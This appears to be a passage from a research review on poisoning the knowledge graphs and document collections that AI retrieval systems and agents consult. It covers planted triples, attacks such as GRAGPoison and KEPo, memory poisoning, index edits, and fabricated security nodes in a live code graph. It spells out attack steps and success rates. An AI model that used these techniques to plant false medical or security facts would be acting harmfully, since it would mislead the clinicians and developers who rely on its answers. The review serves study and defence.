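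An attacker may not need to write a paper. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) altered public datasets and made the false versions available to AI research agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The topics included hiring discrimination and self-driving car safety, but none were medical. In 49.56% of 450 runs, the agent's report supported the false conclusion without a caveat. The agents noticed the manipulation in only 6% of runs.

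In a second set of experiments, the researchers had the agents audit where each dataset came from. The agents looked for papers citing the dataset, checked signs of popularity such as downloads, searched for statistical anomalies, compared the dataset with related ones, and considered whether the data might have been poisoned. With these audits, the attack never fully succeeded, but agents still used the false data in 40% of runs.

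If a scientist published one of the false conclusions in good faith, extraction software could turn it into a triple. Checking whether the authors exist and have released their data might expose a forged abstract, but it would not catch this paper, because its authors would be real and its data public. Gyevnár and colleagues point out that corrupted literature could also spread into the graphs people use to check language models. They describe their scenario as "so far unobserved".

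None of this work documents a deliberate attack on a medical knowledge graph in use, and no such case appears to be publicly known. Saini and Saxena looked for existing contamination and presumed it was untargeted. The bixonimania team was testing chatbots. But the lack of known cases is weak evidence that no attack has happened, because few maintainers check even for retracted papers. A forged paper meant to promote a drug would also be hard to distinguish from one a paper mill sold to a doctor who needed a publication, since provenance records the source of a triple, not the author's motive.

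## False triples in graphs that language models consult

A language model that retrieves triples from a graph (KG-RAG) can use a false triple in its next answer, whereas an embedding model has to train on the triple before its rankings change. But the language model may ignore a triple that contradicts what it learned from other text.

### From question to answer

Suppose a doctor asks which drug is unsafe to combine with the treatment for the disease that causes night tremor. A KG-RAG system answers in three steps:

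1. Entity linking matches names in the question to nodes in the graph. Here it finds "night tremor", the topic entity.
2. Retrieval selects a small part of the graph around that node, ideally including the path to the answer.
3. Generation gives a language model the question and the retrieved triples, and the model writes an answer.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, attacked four systems that differ mainly in how they retrieve. (Zhao also led the work on untargeted attacks on embeddings.)

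- RoG uses a language model trained on the graph to generate likely sequences of relations, then follows them from the topic entity.
- GCR has a small model propose answers, but only ones that a real path in the graph leads to. A general-purpose model then chooses among them.
- SubgraphRAG scores each triple separately by its meaning and its position relative to the topic entity, and passes the best ones on as text.
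- G-retriever picks entities and relations whose embeddings resemble the question's, joins them into a connected piece of the graph, and passes this to the language model as numbers.

### Completing a false path

The attacker in this study can read the graph and add triples, but cannot delete or change any. The attacker knows the question but not its correct answer, and has no access to the retriever, the language model or its instructions. Every planted triple must use entities and relations already in the graph.

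The attacker first uses GPT-4 to generate five wrong but plausible answers and matches them to entities in the graph. A second model generates sequences of relations that are likely to lead to the answer. The attacker follows each sequence from the topic entity, stops one step before the end, and adds a link from there to a wrong answer.

In the example, the sequence is "presents in", "treated by", "interacts with". The first two relations lead from night tremor to Marlow fever and then to Pexatril. If the wrong answer is Brenitol, the attacker plants (Pexatril, interacts with, Brenitol). The graph now contains two matching paths:

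- night tremor → presents in → Marlow fever → treated by → Pexatril → interacts with → Orvalin (true)
- night tremor → presents in → Marlow fever → treated by → Pexatril → interacts with → Brenitol (false)

A retriever that follows this sequence of relations returns both paths. They have the same structure, so the language model can only tell them apart using what it learned about the drugs in training.

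Sometimes the graph lacks a link needed to complete the sequence. The attack then builds the missing steps through randomly chosen entities, so a three-step path can require three planted triples. A random entity may have the wrong type. For example, a planted triple might state that night tremor "presents in" a gene, which a basic type check would reject. Scorpius and ROAR avoid planting such triples.

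The budget is four triples for each wrong answer, or up to 20 per question. Larger budgets brought little further gain.

### The fall in accuracy

Zhao and colleagues used two sets of questions about general facts in Freebase. WebQSP has 1,628 test questions that take one or two steps. Complex WebQuestions (CWQ) has 3,531, about a fifth of which take three or more. Each question comes with its own extract of the graph, averaging about 4,200 triples, and the researchers added the planted triples to these extracts. The table shows how often the system's first answer was correct. For comparison, it includes a test with 20 random false triples about the topic entity.

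| System | WebQSP: clean | WebQSP: random | WebQSP: attack | CWQ: clean | CWQ: random | CWQ: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 79.6% | 77.3% | 48.5% | 56.9% | 52.0% | 40.0% |
| GCR | 78.5% | 78.0% | 69.1% | 53.0% | 51.2% | 47.4% |
| SubgraphRAG | 76.7% | 76.3% | 66.2% | 53.9% | 51.5% | 46.3% |
| G-retriever | 64.5% | 64.3% | 59.6% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

RoG did much worse than the others. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because it uses its own graph-trained model for the final answer, whereas GCR uses a general-purpose one. But when they had GPT-4 write RoG's answers, its F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) still fell by 39%, compared with 46% for RoG's own model. A more likely reason is that the attacker used RoG's own model to generate the relation sequences, so the planted triples completed the paths that RoG searches for. The results for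 the other three systems better indicate what an attacker without that advantage could do.

The attack mostly added wrong answers next to the correct ones. On WebQSP, RoG's response still included at least one correct answer for 75.6% of questions, down from 85.9%. Precision, the share of its answers that were correct, fell from 74.0% to 34.2%. This is expected when the attacker cannot delete the true path. It could still be dangerous in medicine, since a doctor who sees two drugs listed cannot tell which one the attacker added.

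Random false triples did little harm, and this also seems to hold for medical graphs. In *Beyond Reachability* (2026), adding 10% more links of plausible types lowered the share of correct first answers on a set of PrimeKG questions from 77.2% to 74.8%. Larger amounts can matter. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports that a medical fact-checker got worse after the researchers added 20% random links to its graph. But an attacker who knows the question can do more damage with 20 well-placed triples.

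### Retrieval and adoption

A planted triple has to pass two tests before it changes an answer. The system must retrieve it, and the language model must then adopt it, meaning that the attacker's answer appears in the response. The overall success rate is the product of the two:

success rate = retrieval rate × adoption rate among questions with a retrieved false triple

Zhao and colleagues measured how often RoG and SubgraphRAG retrieved planted triples and how often they then adopted the attacker's answer. Each system retrieved at least one planted triple for more than 90% of the questions, but adoption was less frequent. On CWQ, SubgraphRAG adopted an attacker's answer in about half of the cases where it had retrieved one, which gives a success rate of about 45%. A system that retrieved false triples half the time and adopted 90% of them would have the same success rate, but its operator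 would need to improve the language model's judgement first, whereas SubgraphRAG's operator would need to start with the retriever.

RoG was asked what language people speak in the place that appointed Michelle Bachelet to a government position. On the clean graph, it answered "Spanish". After the attack, it retrieved paths to all five of the attacker's answers but gave only three of them, Italian, German and French, along with Spanish. It left out Dutch and Portuguese.

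The gap between retrieving false information and repeating it can be much wider. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about building regulations. Its retriever found about 97% of the planted passages, but the attacker's value replaced the correct one in only about 17% of answers. Systems can also fail to use true facts they retrieve. The system that Kumar and Mishra tested with restructured questions usually retrieved the correct answer but got only 0.68% of the questions right.

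On CWQ, SubgraphRAG gave an attacker's answer first in 29.0% of its responses, but its share of correct first answers fell by only 7.6 percentage points, so most of the attacker's successes were probably on questions that the system would have got wrong anyway. The system might have given some of these answers even without the attack, because GPT-4 chose them for their plausibility, and Zhao and colleagues do not report how often the systems gave them on the clean graph.

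Zhao and colleagues also compared six language models, all using RoG's retrieval. They conclude that models better at reasoning over graphs are also more sensitive to poisoning. The better models did lose more points, but their clean scores were higher to begin with. As a share of the clean score, F1 fell by between 36% and 46% for every model, with no clear trend. GPT-4 lost slightly more than GPT-3.5.

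### What the model already knows

Researchers can measure adoption separately from retrieval by giving the model a false fact directly. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this in *GRACE* with 4,028 multiple-choice questions based on Wikidata. In one condition, they replaced the correct answer in the supplied graph with a false one. Qwen3.5-35B, a recent open-weight model, chose the false answer 42.4% of the time. With the correct graph, it chose the true answer 60.9% of the time, so it resisted only some of the false facts.

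Pham and colleagues score a model as correct if it follows the supplied graph, even when the graph is false. Some results they count as good would therefore be bad if the false facts were planted, and vice versa. They tested a classifier that looks only at the question and skips the graph if the model can probably answer unaided. One version consulted the graph for 32% of questions. This reduced the share of false answers chosen to 32.7%, while accuracy with the correct graph hardly changed, at 59.5%. They count this as a failure, but it would be a partial defence for an operator worried about poisoning. Their own method, which marks the most relevant facts for the model, raised accuracy with the correct graph from 62.8% to 69.0%, but the model also chose the false answer 7.55 percentage points more often.

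A model's own knowledge protects it from bad facts in a graph only on questions it could have answered without the graph. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, facts that belonged to a different question. When the models were free to use their own knowledge, F1 was 0.551 on questions they could already answer and 0.006 on the rest. Canedo stresses that this was not a poisoning test, since the facts were irrelevant and had not been chosen to contradict the right answer.

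Developers often tell a model to answer only from the supplied facts, to keep it from making things up. In Canedo's tests with no facts supplied, that instruction lowered F1 from 0.299 to 0.035. It could also stop a model from using its own knowledge to reject a planted fact, though Canedo did not test this.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, studied the same boundary in medicine. PrimeKG changed the accuracy of four OpenAI models on medical exam questions by no more than 3.4 percentage points, apparently because their training already covered the necessary facts. The researchers then built a graph of fictional drugs and diseases. GPT-5.2 answered 21.3% of the questions correctly without this graph, about what guessing among four options would give, and 100% with it.

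Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, who work for the maker of the graph database they tested, present this result as a reason to use graphs for private and recent data. The result also suggests that a model will accept almost any planted fact about a drug absent from its training data, at least when the graph contains no competing true fact. They did not test whether a false triple could override a fact the model had learned in training.

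Language models may still be able to answer questions about a new drug. The researchers asked about 13 drugs that US regulators approved in 2026, after most of the models' training. Without a graph, the models got about 84% right, largely because drug names contain standard endings that indicate the type of drug. But they answered correctly in only one of 12 attempts for pivekimab sunirine, whose name gives no clue to the rare blood cancer it treats. The models would be likely to accept a false claim about such a drug.

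Medical graphs also change quickly. *PrimeKG-CL* (2026) compares the original PrimeKG of June 2021 with a version that its researchers rebuilt from nine databases in July 2023. About 45% of the links in the later version were new, although some of the difference may come from the rebuilding. A language model whose training ended between the two dates could not have learned the most recent findings.

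### Wrong links in a medical graph

No published test seems to plant chosen triples in a medical graph and measure what a current language model answers from them. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs*, where they examined doubtful links already in PrimeKG. They first asked Qwen3.5-35B yes/no questions, half with the answer "yes", using PrimeKG's links as the answer key.

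| Relation in the question | Without the graph | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Drug treats disease | 92.5% | 98.8% |
| Drug has side effect | 72.1% | 98.3% |
| Drug is unsafe in disease (contraindication) | 53.7% | 95.8% |

The model could already identify most of the treatments but did little better than guessing on contraindications, so it would probably have more basis for rejecting a false treatment than a false contraindication.

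Du and colleagues then compared PrimeKG's contraindications with prescriptions from 183,950 hospital admissions. Doctors reliably avoided the drug in 649 of the drug–disease pairs and reliably prescribed it in 1,817. For example, PrimeKG lists fondaparinux as contraindicated in heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, a dangerous reaction to the blood thinner heparin, although fondaparinux is a standard treatment for the condition. Prescriptions alone do not prove a link wrong, since doctors sometimes knowingly accept a risk. Supplying the graph raised the model's agreement with PrimeKG about equally for both groups, by 10 percentage points for the pairs that prescriptions supported and 13 for those they contradicted. The difference was not significant.

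In another test, the model had to pick one of five drugs by combining a patient's record with the graph. It ranked the right drug first for 57.5% of patients. When the researchers shuffled the retrieved links among the five drugs, that share fell to 18.5%, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing. When they instead deleted only the relevant link, the share was 29.9%, about the same as with no graph.

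An attacker would also avoid claims that a model can easily recognise as false. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which covers text and images instead of graphs, notes that models can correct explicit medical errors from their own knowledge. Its attack therefore uses misinformation that exploits real ambiguity in diagnosis.

Adding triples might hide a true fact without contradicting it. When Du and colleagues limited retrieval to 12 links per drug, accuracy on side effects fell to 64.2%, below the 72.5% the model scored without a graph in the same comparison. PrimeKG lists a median of 43 side effects per drug, so the 12 links usually left out the side effect in question, and the model seemed to treat its absence as evidence that the drug did not cause it. An attacker could try to fill such a list with planted side effects to push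 out a real one, though nobody appears to have tested this.

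## Poisoned documents and graphs built by language models

Zhao and colleagues added their false triples directly to a finished graph. When a language model builds the graph from documents, an attacker can plant triples just by getting text into the collection, as Scorpius did with its forged abstract. But the attacker has to predict what the model will extract from the text and whether the extracted triples will rank high enough for the system to retrieve them.

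### From documents to a graph

*From Local to Global* (2024) introduced Microsoft's GraphRAG, which can answer questions about a whole collection, such as what its main themes are. Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) does badly on these because it gives the language model only the few passages most similar to the question. GraphRAG first builds an index:

1. It splits the documents into chunks.
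2. A language model lists the entities and relations in each chunk and describes them. In the version that *ReTAG* (2025) outlines, the model then decides whether it missed anything and, if so, reads the chunk again.
3. The system merges entries for the same entity or relation. Microsoft's *The Default Configuration Workflow* includes a step in which the model summarises the descriptions collected from different chunks.
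4. The Leiden algorithm divides the graph into communities, which are groups of closely linked entities, with small communities inside larger ones.
5. The model writes a summary of each community, starting with the smallest. According to *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025), a large community's summary draws on those of the smaller communities inside it when the full material is too long.

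A planted fact can therefore affect the description of an entity and the summary of every community that contains it.

GraphRAG can use its index in two ways. Global search finds community summaries that help with the question, gets a partial answer from each, and combines them. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the other method, local search, which selects the entities whose descriptions are most similar to the question and collects their relations. It ranks relations between two selected entities above those with only one, and within each group it ranks the relations of well-connected entities higher. The model also receives the original chunks and the summaries of the communities that contain the most selected entities.

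LightRAG builds its graph in much the same way, but *Respecting Temporal-Causal Consistency* (2025) reports that the model processes about 60% fewer tokens (words or parts of words) during indexing. LightRAG can also add new documents to an existing graph, whereas GraphRAG, as Liang and colleagues used it, needs a complete rebuild. A poisoned document could therefore take effect sooner in LightRAG.

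### Why ordinary document poisoning loses force

In PoisonedRAG, a standard attack on ordinary RAG, the attacker writes passages that repeat the user's question and then state a false answer. The repetition makes the passages look relevant, so the system retrieves them. Liang and colleagues tested the attack with five passages per question, each at most 30 tokens long. They used four sets of about 300 questions each. Three sets covered particular subjects, and the fourth came from MuSiQue, a collection of general-knowledge questions that take several steps to answer. The table shows PoisonedRAG's success rates.

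| Questions | Ordinary RAG | GraphRAG | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 88.4% | 57.6% | 59.6% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 61.9% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 56.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 63.2% |

Liang and colleagues give two main reasons for the drop. First, when the model extracts entities and relations, it may leave out the false detail, or extract the true version instead if the text contains both. Second, a false answer that appears in only a few passages has few links, so its relations rank low. If Pexatril has 40 links in the graph and Brenitol has one, a relation between Marlow fever and Pexatril will usually reach the model before one between Marlow fever and Brenitol.

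The ranking places a false relation whose two entities were both selected above a true relation with only one selected entity, however many links the true relation's entities have. An attacker who gets the false entity selected can therefore overcome some of the advantage of well-connected entities.

### One false relation, several wrong answers

GRAGPoison, Liang and colleagues' attack on GraphRAG, contradicts a fact that several questions depend on. Suppose users ask what side effects the treatment for Marlow fever has and which drugs are unsafe to take with that treatment. Both answers depend on the fact that Pexatril treats Marlow fever. If the system accepts the false claim that Brenitol has replaced Pexatril, it will answer both questions about the wrong drug.

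The attacker can add text to the collection and knows the target questions, but cannot see the other documents or the graph. The attack has three steps:

1. A language model breaks each question into steps and guesses the relations it depends on. The attacker picks the relation that the most questions share, sets those questions aside, and repeats until every question is covered.
2. For each chosen relation, the model writes three versions of a false one, with the same subject but a different object of the same type. The text denies the old fact, dates the change after it and gives a reason.
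3. The model invents five supporting entities and links each one to both ends of the false relation. These extra links raise the false object's rank and make its community more likely to reach the model.

In the example, the supporting entities might be a blood test and a dosing schedule that the text connects to both Brenitol and Marlow fever. Each text is again at most 30 tokens long. The table shows the results when GPT-4o wrote the texts.

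| Questions | Success on GraphRAG | Questions per false relation | Tokens per question | Tokens per question, PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 89.2% | 3.4 | 122 | 148 |
| Geography | 76.1% | 3.4 | 105 | 154 |
| Medicine | 75.8% | 3.2 | 133 | 165 |
| Cybersecurity | 96.4% | 2.3 | 117 | 138 |

The attack uses roughly 100 words of poison text per medical question. Liang and colleagues claim in their introduction that it needs 68% less poison text than PoisonedRAG, but the reductions in this table range from 16% to 32%. The reductions also depend on questions sharing relations, and the question sets were built with this in mind. An attacker interested in only one question would still need all the poison text for its relation.

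These success rates include any wrong answer, and Liang and colleagues do not report how often GraphRAG got the same questions wrong before the attack. In a second test, an attack succeeded only if GraphRAG gave the particular false answer the attacker wanted. The success rate on medical questions was still 73.8%, so ordinary mistakes probably explain little of the result.

Seeing the graph would help the attacker only slightly. When Liang and colleagues gave the attacker the relations behind each question, the success rate on medical questions rose to 83.5%. They also removed parts of this stronger attack one at a time, and the table shows how many percentage points the success rate fell.

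| Part removed | Average fall | Fall on medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that the false fact is more recent | 18.3 | 4.9 |
| Reason for the change | 11.6 | 10.7 |
| Denial of the old fact | 7.0 | 10.7 |
| Choice of a replacement similar to the original | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| Spreading the texts across different chunks | 4.2 | 7.8 |

On average, the claim of recency is the strongest of these. The text uses dates after the language model's training ended, which makes the model less likely to rely on what it learned. But in medicine, the denial and the reason mattered about twice as much as recency. In cybersecurity, removing the claim of recency caused a drop of 32.9 points. A recent date may be more convincing there because malware often changes between versions.

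The supporting entities mattered even more than the wording. Raising their number from zero to three increased success by 40% to 60%, while raising it from five to ten added only about 1%. This fits the explanation that poorly connected facts are less likely to be retrieved.

### Labelling sources by credibility

The most effective defence that Liang and colleagues tried was to write a credibility score into each text. They gave clean sources 5 out of 5 and questionable sources 3 out of 5. This cut the attack's success rate on the MuSiQue questions from 89.2% to 45.7%.

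This test assumes the operator already knows which sources are questionable. An attacker who publishes in a respected journal, or edits a trusted page, might get the full score of 5 out of 5. Even with the right labels, nearly half the answers were still wrong, although some of those may be ordinary mistakes. The labels also served only as advice to the model. Liang and colleagues suggest also using credibility to rank facts during retrieval, which could work better, but they did not test this approach.

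Other defences did little. Rewording medical questions lowered the attack's success by 2.9 points, and letting the model use its own knowledge lowered it by 5.8. Rewording helps little because the new question still depends on the same poisoned relation. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues propose a system that checks the facts for each step of a question separately, which would at least examine that relation on its own.

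### A false fact as the latest development

In *KEPo*, Chen and colleagues describe an attack that relies on presenting a false answer as newer than the current one. They assume that the attacker can question the system and publish text on sites it copies, such as Wikipedia. The attacker first asks the target question to learn the system's current answer. A language model then writes a short history that gives some background, presents the current answer as the older view, describes growing doubts about it, and ends with the false answer, attributed to a recent report. Because the history mentions the genuine facts, extraction links the false ones to entities already in the graph.

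Chen and colleagues explain the design with conditional perplexity, which measures how surprising a text Y is, given existing facts X:

C-PPL(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/n)

Here p is the probability a language model gives to Y, and n is the number of tokens in Y. Suppose a false fact has a perplexity of 20 on its own, and the attacker puts a transition of the same length before it. If the transition has a perplexity of 5 and lowers the false fact's perplexity to 2, the combined text has a perplexity of √(5 × 2), or about 3.2.

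The argument assumes that the false fact becomes almost certain once the model has read the transition. GraphRAG also retrieves facts by similarity and links, not perplexity, so predictable text will not necessarily rank higher. Removing the transitions provides better evidence, since it cut KEPo's success rate against LightRAG's local search from 63.3% to 36.6% on questions about stories.

The medical test used the part of GraphRAG-Bench drawn from the cancer guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres. In one example, the attacker wants the system to replace the standard tests for rectal cancer with PET scans and genetic profiling. Chen and colleagues used a simplified version of GraphRAG to save money. They compared KEPo with earlier attacks, including PoisonedRAG and a refinement of it called CorruptRAG. PoisonedRAG added five texts for each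 question, and the other attacks added one.

| Attack | Ordinary RAG | GraphRAG, local | GraphRAG, global | LightRAG, local | LightRAG, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 72.2% | 15.2% | 10.4% | 14.8% | 13.4% |
| GRAGPoison | 69.9% | 28.7% | 12.6% | 29.7% | 21.9% |
| CorruptRAG | 72.0% | 34.2% | 19.6% | 50.3% | 33.2% |
| KEPo | 71.2% | 63.2% | 43.3% | 57.4% | 42.5% |

Global search was harder to poison because it ranks whole communities, and a single poisoned text is a small part of a community. Linking the texts for several target questions into a larger false community raised KEPo's success by only one or two points.

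KEPo's lead over CorruptRAG is smaller than it appears in the table. On questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack, KEPo succeeded 53.7% of the time against LightRAG's local search, compared with 52.1% for CorruptRAG. Against GraphRAG's local search, the rates were 50.5% and 46.3%. CorruptRAG was not designed for graphs, so its results show that a single text of about 100 words can sometimes poison a graph without graph-specific techniques.

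GRAGPoison did far worse in Chen and colleagues' test on clinical guideline questions than in its own paper, where it succeeded on 75.8% of medical questions. Chen and colleagues had to rebuild the attack from its description. They also scored it more strictly, counting a success only when the response contained the attacker's answer and nothing that conflicted with it. The main reason is probably the questions themselves, since GRAGPoison still succeeded on 80.2% of the MuSiQue questions with GraphRAG's local search. Questions about clinical guidelines are longer and may share fewer relations.

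In LightRAG's local search, KEPo's text reached the top ten results for 69.1% of the medical questions but came first for only 4.9%. KEPo's success rate was 57.4%, so if the model was given only those ten results, it adopted the false answer in about 83% of the cases where they included KEPo's text (57.4 divided by 69.1), far more often than in the LightRAG system for building regulations. A newer or larger model did not help much. KEPo's success rate in local search was 58.2% when Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the answers and 59.3% when the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did.

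Chen and colleagues also tested three defences: rewording the question, telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and filtering out suspicious commands. In GraphRAG's global search, none lowered the attack's success rate on medical questions by even half a percentage point. The last two were very unlikely to work because KEPo's text contains no instructions. The text does cite reports that may not exist, so checking whether they do would be a more relevant defence to test.

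### Changing a few words

An attacker may be able to edit an existing document but not add a new one. Wen and colleagues, in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, designed two attacks of this kind. The first changes the answer to a chosen question. The attacker starts with the entity that the question is about and scores each community containing it:

vulnerability = (1 + D)(1 + C) / log(1 + L)

D measures how many links the entity has within the community, C measures how often it lies on the shortest path between others, and L is the length of the community's summary. A high score means the entity is central and the summary is short, so one edit can change much of what the model reads. A language model then rewrites the chunks around the entity that seem most influential. The attack succeeded 55.8% of the time with one rewritten chunk, 81.3% with two, and 91.2% with three.

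| Document | Stated length in words | Fewest words changed | Average words changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Little Prince* | 94,496 | 48 | 155 | 93.1% |
| Wikipedia on the 2007–2008 financial crisis | 40,223 | 76 | 325 | 89.5% |
| Wikipedia on the Japanese asset price bubble | 44,445 | 113 | 334 | 91.2% |

The paper pairs its 93.1% success rate with the minimum number of changed words, 48, but the average is more than three times as high. The stated lengths also look wrong. The paper lists *The Little Prince* at 94,496 words, but the book has only about 17,000 in English, so the figure is probably a count of characters. If so, the average attack changed nearly 1% of the book, which is still a small edit but a much larger share than the paper reports.

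The second attack is meant to break the whole graph. GraphRAG has to recognise that "the drug", "it" and "Pexatril" can all refer to the same thing. The attacker replaces some of these expressions with vaguer ones, so that the system creates separate nodes or misses relations. Changing 60 words in the Wikipedia article on the Russo-Ukrainian War left only 28% of the original links in GraphRAG's graph, and accuracy fell from 95% to 50%. A simpler attack, which replaced words with synonyms, reduced accuracy to 85%.

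Wen and colleagues wrote only 20 to 30 questions per document, so one question changes a document's score by three to five percentage points. They also don't report how much the graph changes when the model extracts it twice from the same text, so some of the lost links may be due to that ordinary variation. None of the documents was medical.

### Agent memory, finished indexes and altered questions

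Some AI agents store what they learn from conversations in a graph that several users may share. In *ShadowMerge*, Luo, Kang and colleagues (2026) showed that one user can poison the answers another receives by sending a single ordinary message. The message leads the memory system to store a relation with the same entity and type as a true one, but a conflicting value. For example, the true relation might state that nitric oxide is crucial to the effect of a diabetes drug, and the false one that it is not.

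On questions from PubMedQA, which is based on biomedical research papers, the attack succeeded 94.5% of the time, compared with 35.0% for a plain false statement. Across all three sets of tasks, the system retrieved the false relation for 94.8% of questions and gave the attacker's answer for 93.8%, so the model nearly always used the false relation when it was retrieved. Rewording messages before storing them made no overall difference, because the new wording usually kept the same relation. However, each memory held only about 20 other interactions. The attack still succeeded 90.0% of the time in a smaller test with 40 other interactions, but a busy hospital's shared memory would contain far more competing facts.

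Park, Le and Cooper (2026), in *Hop-Decayed Influence*, assume that the attacker can write to the finished index. The attacker changes summaries, adds misleading links or alters stored ranking scores, and leaves the source documents untouched. To choose where to make these changes, the attack adds up each node's influence over a sample of likely questions:

influence(v) = Σ 0.5^d

The sum covers every entity that is named in the questions and lies within four links of node v, and d is the entity's distance from v. A node one link away from an entity in each of four questions scores 4 × 0.5 = 2, twice as much as a node named in only one question.

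The attack turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 88% to 94% of questions. In HippoRAG 2, which ranks entities with a version of PageRank, 49 changes among 311,419 stored items were enough to reach 94.4%. Microsoft's GraphRAG required 300 changes among 6,328 items to reach 91.7%, so only the HippoRAG 2 attack altered a very small share of items.

*GraphRAG-LTM* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks at three levels of access, none of which involves planting facts. At the first level, the attacker sees how the system ranks passages and replaces up to five words in the question with synonyms. At the second, the attacker also has the retriever's gradients, which show which replacements will do the most damage. At the third, the attacker can also delete triples that connect evidence from different documents. In one set of tests on general-knowledge questions, answer F1 fell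 from 52.3% to 37.6% at the first level, 26.2% at the second and 23.7% at the third.

Rewording the question therefore caused most of the damage, and deleting triples added little. Rewording is a less realistic threat than a poisoned document because the attacker has to change someone else's question before it reaches the system.

### What each attacker needs

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the attacker needs to know |
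|---|---|---|
| GRAGPoison | Adds several short texts per relation | The target questions |
| KEPo | Adds one text per question | The question and the system's current answer |
| Word edits for a chosen answer | Edits existing documents | The question and the structure of the graph |
| Word edits against the whole graph | Edits existing documents | The documents |
| ShadowMerge | Sends one message to a shared agent | A likely question and its correct answer |
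| Hop-Decayed Influence | Edits the finished index | Typical questions and the graph |
| GraphRAG-LTM | Rewords questions, then deletes triples | The ranking, then the retriever, then the graph |

Wen and colleagues describe an attacker who has no access to the graph, but their first attack calculates its scores from the graph's communities. The attacker would therefore have to build a copy of the graph from the same documents. Chen and colleagues left the attack out of their comparison because it requires access to the database.

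GRAGPoison and KEPo are the easiest attacks to imagine against a medical system that reads public sources. KEPo also requires the attacker to query the system, which a public chatbot allows but a hospital's internal tool may not. As with Scorpius, however, the researchers put the texts directly into the collection, so nobody had a chance to reject them.

The attacker's type of access also affects recovery. Rebuilding the index from clean documents would undo the changes made by Hop-Decayed Influence. After a GRAGPoison or KEPo attack, a rebuild would extract the same false facts again unless the operator first found and removed the poisoned text.

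## Fabricated nodes in a live code graph queried by AI agents

*Hop-Decayed Influence* assumes that the attacker can write to a finished index. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues had that kind of access to a company's live code graph of about 42 million nodes. With the owner's authorisation, they planted 19 test nodes, recorded how AI agents responded, and then deleted the nodes.

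### How an agent queries the graph

The nodes in a code graph represent items such as functions (named pieces of a program), packages and projects, and the links record relationships such as one function calling another. Suppose a developer asks an agent whether a program is protected against SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form and the program runs them. The agent's language model writes a query for the functions between the form and the database, then bases its answer on the nodes and links that the query returns.

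The database returns exact matches, so a planted node only needs the name, type and links that the query specifies. The attacker doesn't have to move an embedding, as ROAR does, or write text that a retriever will rank highly, as KEPo does.

### A safety function that does not exist

One protection against SQL injection is a function that cleans whatever the user typed before it reaches the database. In the scenario that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested most, the attacker plants three function nodes and links them in a chain:

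- (request handler, calls, input cleaner)
- (input cleaner, calls, database function)

The company's source code contains no such input cleaner. The planted node has a normal-looking name, and its properties list it as compliant with guidance from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security advice. Before the attack, agents correctly reported that the graph contained no such function. Afterwards, they found the chain and concluded that the program was protected. That conclusion follows from the graph's data, but a developer who relies on it will leave the weakness in place.

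One scenario used three planted nodes, or 0.000007% of the graph. Another used four to make an agent report that the company was collecting its security logs, when the address in the graph belonged to the attacker. In a third, a planted package with an internal-sounding name depended on a malicious library. A quick check of direct dependencies would miss that library. The attack worked because the agent searched more thoroughly, following the chain to the end and listing the library as a normal dependency.

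### Changing a genuine node

An attacker can also edit the properties of a real function without changing the graph's structure. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues changed three properties to make a function appear to handle database queries safely, follow OWASP guidance and have passed a security review.

Three models accepted the false properties in all 89 valid trials. The researchers then showed the models two dated snapshots, from before and after the change. The models still accepted the claim in 88 of 89 trials, treating the change as a routine update. A developer's real fix for a weakness would look the same in the graph.

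In these trials the researchers put the data into the user's message as text. When they presented the invented function the same way, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro never accepted it in 30 trials each. Editing a genuine node may be a more persuasive attack than inventing one. The comparison is imperfect, though, because in the question about properties the researchers asked the models to judge from the listed values, and "yes" is the natural answer based on those values alone.

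### Nine models, 269 valid trials

The main experiment covered nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 30 trials each. Each model had a tool for querying the graph and had to answer yes or no on whether the program was protected against SQL injection. One trial timed out, and the models accepted the false claim in all of the other 269. A second scenario, about a planted package, gave the same result in all 270 trials.

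In this experiment, the models' tool returned the same three planted nodes for every query instead of searching the company's graph, so the 269 trials measure what a model does with false data once it has retrieved it. To test retrieval as well, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues repeated the experiment with a real database that contained the planted nodes. The acceptance rates were consistent with those in the first test, so the models' own queries were evidently good enough to find the nodes.

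Two members of the research team labelled each answer as trusting, sceptical or mixed. They agreed on 94% of answers, and a third rater settled the rest. Six of the 30 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 were first labelled "mixed", but the researchers later counted them as trusting. All six said the weakness appeared to be dealt with, and their caveats were not about whether the data was reliable. Counting them as trusting seems fair, since a developer would probably take such an answer as a yes. If they are left out of the trusting count, Sonnet's rate of trusting answers is 80% and the total number of trusting answers falls from 269 to 263.

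Thirty trials are also not many. Even a perfect 30 out of 30 is compatible with a true acceptance rate as low as 88%.

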